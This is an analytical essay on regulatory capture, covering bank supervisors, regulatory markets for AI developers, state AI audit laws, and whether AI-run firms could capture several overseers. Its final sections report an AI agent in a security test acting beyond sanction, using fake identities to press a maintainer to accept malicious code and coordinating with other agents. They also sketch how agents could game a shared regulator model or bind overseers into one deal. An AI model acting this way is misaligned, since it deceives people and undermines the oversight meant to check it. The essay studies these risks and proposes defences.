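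Talking Points Memo reported that Justice Amy Coney Barrett admitted the two rulings were in "serious tension". Barrett asked how history could support both a rule without exceptions and an exception to it. The Court justified the exception by the Federal Reserve's role in monetary policy, but the Fed's governors also examine banks and issue orders against them, much as the OCC and the FDIC do. Jones Day's *SCOTUS* (2026) notes that it is still unclear how far the Fed may exercise this kind of executive power while its governors are protected from dismissal at will.

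For now, the president can remove the leaders of some federal bank supervisors more easily than others. He can dismiss the comptroller who runs the OCC, and the reasoning in *Slaughter* appears to cover the FDIC's directors too. Federal Reserve governors have more protection, which may help explain why the only recorded dissent over United Texas Bank came from a governor, Barr. He had given up the post of vice chair for supervision in early 2025 to avoid a dispute over whether Trump could remove him from it, but he kept his vote as a governor. A single dissent is weak evidence, however, and the other governors had the same protection and did not join it.

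### How influence over a superior reaches every agency

When several agencies share a superior, adding more of them raises the cost of capture only until the superior becomes the cheaper target.

In the example of the developer's loans, if exposing one deal would expose the others, the bank must pay at least $200,000 in total to silence two examiners and $450,000 to silence three. Suppose an official above the examiners would tell them all to leave the bank alone in return for a favor worth $300,000. The bank would do better to pay the examiners directly if there were two, but would go to the official if there were three or more. The cost of capture would then stay at $300,000 however many examiners the government added.

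A president or cabinet minister would usually be far harder to bribe than an examiner, because the press and the opposition watch them closely and they have more to lose. But their influence is worth more, since it covers every agency and every bank. If a softer policy would save 50 banks $2 million each, they would have $100 million at stake and could share the cost of pursuing it. A whole industry therefore has reason to target a superior, even when no single firm could afford the effort. Most of that effort would be legal, in the form of lobbying, campaign donations and argument.

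An industry can also persuade agencies more easily when they share a superior. If the agencies are independent, it has to convince several sets of officials, some of whom may spot the flaw in its case. If one secretary accepts the argument and sets policy for all of them, a skeptical official further down has little chance to block it. The secretary may not have to give an instruction, because agency heads who can lose their jobs at any time have reason to guess what their superior wants.

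The risk is greater when the superior has an interest in the firm. In August 2026 the OCC preliminarily approved a bank charter for World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency venture with ties to the president's family, as Law360's *Trump-Backed Crypto Co. Gets Initial OK For Bank Charter* reported. The application may well have met the usual standards, so the approval is not evidence of improper influence. But the president can dismiss the head of the OCC, so outsiders have little way to tell whether that official felt free to refuse.

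A political superior can easily change written rules and general priorities but seldom knows what is in a particular loan file. Examiners can ignore a problem without being told to, and if they want to report one, they can still record it where an inspector general or a later administration may find it. A sympathetic superior is therefore more useful to a firm that wants lighter rules than to one that wants to hide a specific loss, unless the superior is willing to intervene in individual cases.

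State supervisors are the main part of the US system that does not answer to the president. A state banking commissioner has a different political superior, so the same favor or argument in Washington will not reach both superiors. A state supervisor therefore adds more protection against capture than another federal agency would, though Texas did not object to United Texas Bank's departure.

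## Models and laws that give AI developers several overseers

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who works at the AI company Anthropic, propose that AI developers choose between private supervisors, as US banks can between public ones. Anthropic is one of the developers that would have to choose a supervisor.

Under the model in *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026), the government sets the goals of regulation, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. Private regulators, which may be businesses or nonprofits, earn a license by showing that their methods achieve these goals. Each AI developer must buy oversight from a licensed regulator, but it can choose which one and switch later. The regulator sets requirements, monitors the developer and may fine it, while the government audits the regulators. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield,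 2020), an earlier version, distinguishes this model from self-regulation because the government sets the goals.

A government worried about bioweapons, for example, would license companies that attack AI models to expose their weaknesses, a practice called red teaming. A panel of experts would judge whether a company's tests justify high confidence that a model cannot help terrorists make certain toxins. Hadfield and Clark expect competition for clients to attract money and engineers to build better tests. They doubt governments can develop such tests themselves.

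Under Hadfield and Clark's proposal, AI developers would choose their regulator, and the government would oversee the regulators. Hadfield and Clark argue that regulators would compete only on cost and efficiency, because one that missed the government's targets would lose its license. This works only if the government can measure results. It can count car accidents, but a regulator that tests carelessly for bioweapon risks may look as good as a careful one for years. US bank supervisors are also meant to apply common standards, yet they seem to give overly generous ratings to banks that switch charters.

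Hadfield and Clark concede several dangers. If only two or three companies build a certain kind of AI, they may not provide enough business to keep several regulators competing. One regulator could come to dominate, or the regulators could collude. A regulator could also help its clients cheat to keep their business. Hadfield and Clark propose safeguards including competition law, limits on market share, rules that make switching easy, and a credible threat to revoke licenses. Rival regulators would have reason to expose cheating, and the government would have to watch perhaps five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies. But they warn that the scheme fails if the government neglects its own oversight, as they say happened with credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and with Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes.

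If AI developers can easily switch regulators, the government can more readily revoke a bad regulator's license, but developers can also more readily leave a strict one. The small number of leading developers makes this problem worse. If five regulators shared six clients as evenly as possible, four would each depend on a single client.

### Two ways to pay private regulators

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, used a game model to study what a government should reward private regulators for. The model has 50 regulators and 50 AI companies, which gradually copy their most successful peers. Each regulator either invests in good tests, at a cost of 1, or saves the money and catches nobody. The companies see whether the regulator has invested and follow one of three strategies: always develop AI safely, never do so, or do so only if the regulator has invested.

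In the model, companies race in pairs for a large prize. Skipping safety work makes a company faster, but it may cause a disaster that makes the company lose the prize. If the regulator catches an unsafe company, it slows that company to half the speed of a safe one. The table applies the model's formulas to one of its main examples. An unsafe company is 1.5 times as fast as a safe one and has a 60 percent risk of disaster, the prize is worth 100 per unit of time, and safety work costs 1. A regulator that has invested catches an unsafe company 60 percent of the time.

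| Companies' choices | Payoffs if the regulator has not invested | Payoffs if it has |
|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 49 each | 49 each |
| One safe, one unsafe | Safe −1, unsafe 60 | Safe 39, unsafe 44 |
| Both unsafe | 30 each | 19 each |

Without good tests, each company does better by being unsafe whatever its rival does, although both would earn more if both were safe. Good tests make being safe the better choice for each company. Bova and colleagues use the term "dilemma zone" for the conditions in which companies choose to be unsafe but society would prefer them to be safe. At this speed advantage, the payoffs imply that the zone covers disaster risks from about 33 percent to about 78 percent.

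The government could pay regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch. Or it could pay every regulator and take the money back if it discovers that the regulator missed unsafe conduct. Bova and colleagues call the second method a vigilant incentive.

| What companies do | Bounty: regulator invests, does not invest | Vigilant incentive: regulator invests, does not invest |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1, 0 | 0.2, 1.2 |
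| Always unsafe | −0.28, 0 | −0.57, 0 |
| Safe only if the regulator has invested | −1, 0 | 0.2, 0 |

Under the bounty, regulators never gain by investing. A larger bounty would cover the cost if companies stayed unsafe, but companies that watch the regulator become safe once it invests, so it has nobody to catch. Regulators therefore stop investing, and companies in the dilemma zone stay unsafe. The vigilant incentive makes investing worthwhile in the last row, where good tests change what companies do. In simulations with this incentive, many regulators in the dilemma zone invested and deterred unsafe conduct. Some did not invest, because a regulator whose clients are always safe earns more by neglecting its tests.

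In the formal models of split supervision, the best approach is close to paying supervisors a bounty for what they find. A bank's riskiness is fixed in those models, and the supervisor is tempted only to hide her findings, so paying for them keeps her honest. AI companies, however, adjust their conduct to the regulator, so good oversight may produce no findings, and a bounty would not reward it.

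The vigilant incentive depends on the government discovering what a careless regulator missed, and the model assumes that it always does. If the government discovered fewer than about 83 percent of these failures, a payment of 1.2 would no longer make investing worthwhile in the last row. A payment of 4 would be enough if the government discovered just over a quarter of them, but it would cost more.

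Bova and colleagues also compared the market with a single government regulator that was equally good at catching unsafe companies. Unlike the market, the government regulator eliminated unsafe conduct throughout the dilemma zone. But it slowed companies down when the risk was low enough that society would have preferred speed, while private regulators stopped investing in many of those cases. They prefer the market for this reason, but add that excessive regulation matters much less if an AI disaster would also do great harm to people outside the industry.

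The model does not test whether the market resists capture, because its regulators cannot make side contracts. The payoffs suggest that they would be tempted to. A company whose rival is safe earns 60 by being unsafe unnoticed and 49 by being safe, so a regulator's silence is worth 11 to it. The regulator risks losing a payment of 1.2. If the two sets of payoffs are in the same units, any bribe between 1.2 and 11 leaves both better off. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that companies' rewards to regulators for approval could exceed anything the government offers.

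They nevertheless suggest that a market of many regulators with overlapping duties would be harder to capture than one public regulator, because even a powerful company would struggle to collude with most of them. This is a conjecture, since they did not model capture. It also assumes that the company would need to collude with most of the regulators. In the model, each company answers to only one. Under Hadfield and Clark's proposal, the company picks that regulator, so it only has to win over the most willing one.

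*Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025), a later simulation, leaves this question open. Language models played a user, a developer and a regulator. When the user's trust depended on the regulator's reputation, GPT-4o players became more trusting and compliant in single-round games. In the same setting, Mistral Large users withheld their trust, developers broke the rules and regulators were lenient. Over ten rounds, GPT-4o developers and regulators became less cooperative, while Mistral Large ones recovered after an early decline. Because the results depend so heavily on the language model, they are weak evidence about human regulators. The game also has only one regulator, which cannot take bribes, and the paper leaves competing regulators and relocating companies to future work.

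### Who picks and pays the overseers

US states have adopted only parts of a regulatory market. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) surveys laws and bills on outside evaluators as of October 2026. California's SB 813 lets evaluators apply for official approval but does not require any developer to use one. Under Illinois's SB 315, large developers must hire auditors, though the bill names no body to approve them.

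California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require large developers to publish their plans for managing severe risks. The law firm Akerman points out that neither state has a clear way to check whether a developer follows its plan. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither law requires an independent audit.

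Illinois tries to fill this gap. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), large developers must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* explains that the auditor can have no financial tie to the developer apart from the fee, which cannot depend on the result. The law firm Wilson Sonsini adds that the developer must give the auditor whatever is reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents.

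These rules prevent a developer from paying more for a favorable report, but it can still replace a strict auditor the next year, and an auditor who wants repeat business will keep that in mind. Gujarat's factories hired their pollution auditors in much the same way before the trial there. Kalkar and colleagues compare the arrangement to the market for credit ratings before 2008, when a bank could go to another agency if the first refused it a top rating.

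Even an honest auditor may provide limited protection, because the audit mainly checks whether a developer keeps its own promises. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* lists subjects the developer's plan must cover, such as the security of unreleased models and the use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks. But a developer that promises little on these subjects will pass the audit more easily.

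The federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). They later agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31 and set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) sees a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who will audit the auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI audits and could gain from a stricter rule, but the question is fair. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering making the accord binding.

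| Arrangement | Who picks the overseer | Who pays for outside audits | Can a developer escape by moving? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | State law | Nobody; none required | Probably not, if it still serves Californians |
| New York RAISE Act | State law | Nobody; none required | Probably not, if it still serves New Yorkers |
| Illinois SB 315 | State law for public officials; the developer for its auditor | The developer, from 2028 | Probably not, but it can change auditors |
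| White House accord | The developer | The developer | It need not move, because it can withdraw |

An AI developer can't escape regulation by moving as easily as a bank can by switching charters, because states commonly regulate companies that do business with their residents, wherever those companies have their headquarters. A developer would probably have to stop serving a state's residents to escape its law, and few would give up their customers in California or New York.

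The three state laws therefore overlap. If each state can bring its own case, a developer that breaks a promise in all three needs every state to stay silent, as under consent of all. But state officials will depend heavily on the developer's own reports, and a second office adds little protection if it reads the same misleading report. In Illinois, for example, developers must report critical safety incidents to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general within 72 hours, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026).

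Kalkar and colleagues don't want developers to choose their own evaluators. Under their plan, developers would pay compulsory fees into a common fund, and an independent administrator would assign evaluators and pay them from it. A separate reserve would cover repeat tests that neither the developers nor the original evaluators could veto. The plan resembles the Gujarat reforms. Because the administrator would become a single target for capture, the plan would bar developers and evaluators from governing it and have a public body approve its budget.

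Assigning evaluators would do less to prevent capture by persuasion, because it matters little which evaluator the administrator assigns if most already find the same argument convincing. Kalkar and colleagues note that the few qualified evaluators often share professional circles and views about AI risk with developers' staff. Many evaluators also own shares in the companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that lead auditors hold no direct stake in the company they audit and that people wait before moving between jobs at auditors and developers.

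### One federal regime or several state ones

Congress could replace the state laws with a single federal regime. Kalkar and colleagues describe a discussion draft from June 2026, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, that would override some state laws on AI. It would require twice-yearly audits of the most advanced models by evaluators licensed by the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The FRONTIER AI Act, a bill introduced in July, would require assessments every six months by evaluators licensed through the Commerce Department. Either proposal would combine official approval of evaluators with compulsory use of them, which California and Illinois adopted separately.

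Supporters of a single regime can point out that developers usually release the same model nationwide. Reporting the same incident under several definitions and deadlines costs a developer money without making its model safer, although Skadden notes that the Illinois law generally follows the California and New York ones. DLA Piper (2026) sees the laws as an emerging national standard in practice, so legislators in three states are setting policy for people who cannot vote for them. A federal agency could also bring together scarce technical experts that the states would otherwise compete for. It could require audits nationwide, perhaps before 2028.

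The main argument against overriding state laws is that no one else could act if the federal regulator became too lenient. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president can dismiss, so a developer with allies in the White House might not need influence anywhere else. State attorneys general answer to different voters or governors. A broad override would remove their powers, which are most valuable when federal officials do not want to act.

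The effect of setting aside state laws would also depend on what replaced them. The June draft would protect evaluators from lawsuits except for willful misconduct, which would reduce the legal risk of being careless. Hadfield and Clark note that credit rating agencies had similar protection before 2008. Another draft, which Anthropic circulated in Congress, would let the government act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk. According to Kalkar and colleagues, this means a danger such as a cyberattack or a loss of control that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. If Congress adopted such a high threshold and also set aside state laws, neither the federal government nor the states might be able to act on more common harms.

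Congress could combine uniform rules with several enforcers by setting one standard and one reporting form and letting state attorneys general enforce them alongside the federal agency. Developers would no longer have to prepare duplicate reports, though officials in different states might still read the same rule differently. To avoid a case, a developer would still have to satisfy officials who do not share a superior.

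## Whether one AI-run organization could capture several overseers at once

In an AI-run organization, AI agents make most decisions and handle most dealings with outsiders. The evidence on whether such an organization could capture several overseers is indirect, and none of it documents one capturing even a single regulator. It comes mainly from persuasion experiments on paid volunteers, mass letter campaigns and a security test that went wrong.

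The security test comes closest, because an AI agent tried to win over a human gatekeeper. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well AI models could solve a hacking challenge. It had given them internet access and switched off their developers' misuse filters. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 model. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused.

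The maintainer was a single gatekeeper with no legal powers, so the incident is very different from the capture of a regulator. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. In some runs, a faulty prompt led it to believe that no permitted solution existed, but it also misbehaved in runs without this problem. AISI cannot say how likely such behavior is outside its tests.

In October, AISI (2026) examined how much the model's own failure to respect its limits had contributed. The technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026), describes simulated repeats of the test. The model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

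A firm whose agents behaved like this could put improper pressure on its supervisors without any person having ordered it. Investigators might then find nobody with the deliberate intent that Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture requires.

A firm that wanted several lenient overseers could try to win over each one separately, make a single deal with all of them, or influence something they all depend on.

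### Working on each overseer separately

The claim that a bank must double its effort to capture two supervisors holds only if the second takes about as much effort to capture as the first. This is roughly true for a human lobbying team, which has to learn each agency's rules, find out who makes the decisions, prepare a case and answer questions about it. AI agents could do this work for five agencies with little more effort than for one.

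They would do much less to reduce the price of a bribe. The examiner of the developer's loans would risk her career just as much whoever made the offer. But agents might find favors that suit each official better. If this raised τ, the share of each unit spent on a bribe that benefits the supervisor, from 0.5 to 0.8, the reward needed to keep each of two separate supervisors honest in the earlier example would rise from 2 to 3.2 per finding.

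AI has a clearer advantage in persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had picked the issues and prepared for about eight hours. They moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with a neutral chat, and AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than that. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and professional fundraisers by 7.

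AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it gives. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held AI to the debaters' speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had extra coaching. Conversations with more checkable claims persuaded people more, whether or not the claims were accurate. Participants mostly couldn't tell which persuaders were giving them false information.

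These participants had no duty to check anything and no access to files or colleagues. AI's lead over human persuaders was also smaller among people who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0. Both facts suggest that a bank examiner would be harder to persuade than a survey volunteer, though no one in the experiments had a comparable job. But Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI systems with aims of their own could use persuasion on the people who audit them.

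The effect also faded, from 12.9 points just after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. The fading would matter little to a firm seeking a single favorable vote the next day. A firm that wants years of lenient supervision would have to persuade its overseers repeatedly, but AI agents could do this cheaply.

Some writers doubt that AI persuasion has much effect outside experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that every political campaign and intelligence agency can now use highly persuasive AI, yet there is no evidence of it working in practice. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, likewise expects that turning this ability into real influence may be harder than it looks. One obstacle is that most people never have a long political discussion with a chatbot. This is less of an obstacle for a regulated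 firm, because its overseers have to read what it sends them and reply.

An overseer who accepts a firm's correct argument is regulating well. Persuasion leads to capture only when it makes overseers serve the firm at the public's expense, which is hard for outsiders to recognize.

### Letters from people who did not write them

A firm can also try to persuade overseers that the public is on its side. In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles, voted 7–5 against fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. It had received more than 20,000 comments opposing the plan, while most proposals attract fewer than ten. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times investigation, traced the comments to CiviClick, a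 company that advertises an AI-powered advocacy platform. The consultant who hired CiviClick is a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the region's gas utility, but he did not answer questions about who had paid.

The agency's staff became suspicious. One of the emails thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own staff had written. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that the staff contacted 172 people named on the comments. Only five replied, and three of them knew nothing about the comments. State lawmakers later asked California's attorney general to investigate, according to CleanTechnica's *California lawmakers urge attorney general to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026).

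CiviClick's chief executive denies that the company used AI in this campaign, so it is uncertain whether AI wrote any of the comments. Their effect is also uncertain. People inside the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the comments almost certainly influenced the vote. But a federal prosecutor had threatened to take the board to court, almost 40 local governments opposed the rules, and many residents who joined the meeting objected to the cost. Board members may honestly have believed that the public opposed the rules. The case also falls short of Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture, which requires a lasting shift rather than a single vote.

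The method is easy to repeat elsewhere. Air regulators in the San Francisco Bay Area received opposition emails through Speak4, another company that advertises AI, and ten of the supposed senders said they had sent nothing. In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline and learned that the named constituents had not written them. Takemura does not link these campaigns to a single client, but a client that wanted to reach several regulators could buy the same service for each.

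The number of comments alone should have less effect on US federal agencies. Marcum and Paine, both former officials who handled public comments, point out in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (2026) that the law does not require agencies to consider how many comments they receive. The substance of each distinct argument matters more under the law. AI could still make work for an agency by producing thousands of distinct arguments.

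### The risk of exposure

Each improper offer gives somebody a chance to report it. If a firm makes five offers and each has a 0.1 chance of being reported, the chance that at least one is reported is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 0.41.

How much this deters the firm depends on how many overseers it needs to capture. Suppose each approach has a 0.2 chance of succeeding, a 0.1 chance of being reported and a 0.7 chance of being refused without a report. The firm approaches up to three overseers, one at a time, and stops when it has captured enough of them, can no longer capture enough, or is reported.

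| | Chance of success | Chance of a report |
|---|---|---|
| Consent of any | 0.438 | 0.219 |
| Consent of all | 0.008 | 0.124 |
| Consent of all, with a 0.5 chance of success per approach | 0.125 | 0.175 |

When the firm needs only one approval, it is twice as likely to succeed as to be reported. When it needs all three, it is more than 15 times as likely to be reported as to succeed. In the last row, AI agents have made each approach far more effective, but the firm is still more likely to be reported than to succeed.

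AI agents could also reduce the risk of exposure in another way. A human employee who arranges a side contract may later confess, perhaps after a quarrel with the firm. If half of the 0.1 risk comes from the firm's own staff, replacing them with agents that never confess cuts it to 0.05 per approach. The chance that at least one of five approaches is discovered then falls from 0.41 to 0.23. However, agents usually work through written messages and software logs, which investigators can demand, and deleting the logs would give investigators another reason for suspicion.

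This arithmetic applies to bribes and fraud. An overseer has nothing to report when a firm sends her a long, lawful argument, so persuading several overseers is much less risky for the firm than bribing them.

### Binding the overseers into one deal

In the formal models, separate supervisors are better than a single one only if each bargains with the bank alone. Human officials find joint deals hard to arrange because each must trust the others not to take the money and report the bank anyway.

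A go-between could overcome some of this distrust, and AI agents could do the job cheaply. They could tell each overseer what the others had found, settle how to divide the payment, and withhold it until every report was clean. A bank receives its own examination reports, so its agents could check whether the overseers had kept their promises.

Human go-betweens already arrange bribes, but the coupon scheme for truckers at Gebang covered only a single weigh station rather than several agencies. In Ryvkin and Serra's laboratory experiment, participants playing officials could not sustain their collusion even when they could talk to each other.

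There is no comparable evidence of AI agents binding officials together. In the UK incident, one agent left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. This shows that AI systems can coordinate without instructions, but those agents were all working on the same task and, unlike officials, did not risk their careers by cooperating. If agencies began to delegate examinations to AI agents, a firm's agents might be able to deal directly with the agencies' agents, and this difference between agents and officials would matter less.

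A joint deal is also fragile because each member can expose all the others. Suppose each overseer has a 0.1 chance of confessing in any year. A deal with one overseer then has a 0.73 chance of lasting three years, compared with 0.39 for a deal with three. A government could weaken joint deals further by promising immunity and a reward to the first overseer who confesses. AI agents can watch what the overseers report, but they cannot easily stop an overseer from talking to a prosecutor.

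### Influencing something the overseers share

The redundancy argument relies on overseers being captured independently, and a shared cause removes that independence. If the three overseers, each with a 0.2 chance of capture, also face a 0.1 chance that something captures all of them at once, the chance that all three are captured rises from 0.008 to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.008, or about 0.107. The table shows how much different reforms would help.

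| Overseers | Chance of capturing each one separately | Chance of a shared cause | Chance that all fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.2 | none | 0.008 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.107 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.100 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.101 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.058 |

Making each overseer twice as hard to capture reduces the total risk only slightly, about as much as adding two more overseers. Halving the chance of a shared cause of capture nearly halves the total risk. A firm that works this out will target whatever the overseers have in common, because it then needs only one approach instead of three and is less likely to be exposed.

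The most familiar shared cause of capture is a political superior who can dismiss several agency heads. Overseers may also rely on the same outside evaluator. After the July incident, AISI planned an independent review by METR, an organization that tests AI models. Anthropic also has an agreement with METR, initially for eight weeks, connected with its own investigation of security incidents. Using METR for both reviews may be sensible, because few organizations can do this work, and nothing suggests anybody has tried to influence METR. But if several regulators accepted one evaluator's report, a firm that misled the evaluator would mislead all of them.

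Even a website can be a weak point that several agencies share. Many US agencies collect public comments through regulations.gov, which the General Services Administration (GSA) runs. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, found that the form asked anyone attaching a file how many people the comment represented, and the site added the answer, up to 999,999, to the public count. When they tested this on one proposal, its count rose from 310 to more than a million by the next day. Reporters cited 500,000 comments on a different proposal that had received about 164,000. The GSA removed the question from the form in September 2026. The flaw distorted what journalists and the public believed about several agencies' proposals at once, but it gave nobody control over an agency's decisions.

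### When overseers use the same AI model

If overseers relied on the same AI model to read firms' files, the model would be a more powerful shared cause of capture. US agencies are already experimenting with AI in writing rules. Newhouse (2026), in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, reports concern that this could make agencies' decisions harder to explain and defend. Former officials warn that courts may overturn some of those decisions, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). These concerns are about the quality and legality of rules, and are not evidence that a firm has influenced an agency's model.

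Buying one model for the whole government would save money and simplify security checks, but it would also give agencies with different staff and legal powers the same blind spots. If the model's summary of the bank's files for one examiner omitted the developer's loans, its summaries for the others probably would too. The examiners' agreement would then be no more reassuring than the FDIC's agreement with the OCC about Colonial Bank, which was based largely on the OCC's reports.

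The supplier could also tilt the model on purpose. An AI developer that sold its model to the agencies overseeing it would have both the means and a motive. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied how well a hidden tilt works on ordinary users. They built a chatbot and randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view on a universal basic income whenever the conversation gave it a natural opening. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of those groups also had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end.

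The hidden arguments moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation. On a yes-or-no question about a $1,500 monthly payment, these effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. The difference was partly because 40 percent of the covert group never saw the message, even after the researchers added features that encouraged talk about the economy. But the estimated effect on those who did see it was only 0.068 standard deviations. Users in the covert group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

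An examiner would ask the model about the bank every day, so a tilted model would have far more opportunities to influence her than it would with these users. More importantly, it could mislead her by leaving the developer's loans out of a summary, which would give her no argument to notice or resist. Velez and colleagues did not test omissions, so the small effects they found are only partly reassuring.

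A firm that did not supply the model could try to write documents that the model would rate favorably. If the agencies' model is sold to the public, the firm's agents can test 300 versions of a loan report on their own copy without any regulator knowing, whereas somebody would report a firm that tried 300 versions of a bribe on an examiner. If each version of the report independently has a 1 percent chance of hiding the problem, the chance that at least one works is about 95 percent, and that version may work on every agency that uses the model in the same way.

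An agency can guard against this by keeping its instructions to the model secret, changing them regularly and having people read a random sample of the original files. Overseers could also use models from different suppliers, although models trained on similar data may share some blind spots.

### What overseers can do in return

Overseers can use AI too. Their AI agents could check a bank's claims against its accounts, or compare what it has told different agencies. An AI-run firm that tailors its story to each overseer could be exposed by this comparison. Under the formal models, supervisors should avoid sharing their findings with each other, so a separate office could make the comparison instead.

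Random checks also work well when a firm submits a large volume of material. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. If a firm makes 37 claims to an agency, four of them false, and the agency checks ten at random, it has a 73 percent chance of finding at least one falsehood. If the firm makes ten times as many claims, with ten times as many falsehoods, ten checks still have a 69 percent chance. Submitting more material therefore gives a dishonest firm little protection, provided that one proven falsehood brings a serious penalty.

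Agencies could also limit the length of submissions, since AI lost its lead over coached debaters when it had to write as briefly and slowly as they did. AI's arguments would still be persuasive under such a limit, because those debaters were persuasive too. Agencies would also lose some useful information from honest firms.

The human defenses are older and have had some success. The software maintainer held firm, and public records helped journalists trace the letters in Los Angeles. But the agency staff's suspicions did not stop the vote there, and AISI admits that in several instances the margin between failure and success was narrow. These defenses also depend on people who are in a position to refuse. An agency that lets AI systems handle its routine reviews may save money by removing those people.

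### Signs that several overseers have been captured

The clearest warning would be several overseers becoming more lenient towards the same firm at about the same time, without a public reason. Overseers can become more lenient for many innocent reasons, such as a new law that relaxes the rules, a policy change openly announced by a superior, or an improvement in the firm's finances. Investigators should therefore look first for a published explanation, then check whether it covers this firm and not only its industry.

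Confirming that one overseer has been captured is good reason to examine the others. If three overseers each have a 20 percent chance of being captured separately, and there is a 10 percent chance that a shared cause captures all three, then finding that a given overseer has been captured means there is a 38 percent chance that all three have been. If no shared cause were possible, that chance would be 4 percent. If all three have been captured, there is a 93 percent chance that a shared cause was present, so it makes sense to start by examining what they have in common.

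Investigators can check a suspected cause by comparing overseers who share it with overseers who do not. If federal supervisors become more lenient toward a bank but a state supervisor with the same files does not, the cause may be in Washington. If only the agencies that use a particular AI model miss the developer's loans, the model is the first thing to suspect. Investigators can test it by giving it the same file under another bank's name, or by comparing its summary with one a person wrote from the original documents. Velez and colleagues suggest that outside auditors could detect a biased chatbot by watching for changes in its answers to the same questions.

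The overseers' reports may contain clues. Examiners who have each read the files normally word their findings differently and disagree on small points. Identical phrases, or the same unexplained gap in every report, suggest a common source, though it may only be a shared template. A surprise inspection that finds much more than the routine ones did is stronger evidence, as it was in Gujarat. Records of meetings and messages may show that one go-between was in contact with all the overseers shortly before they changed their minds.
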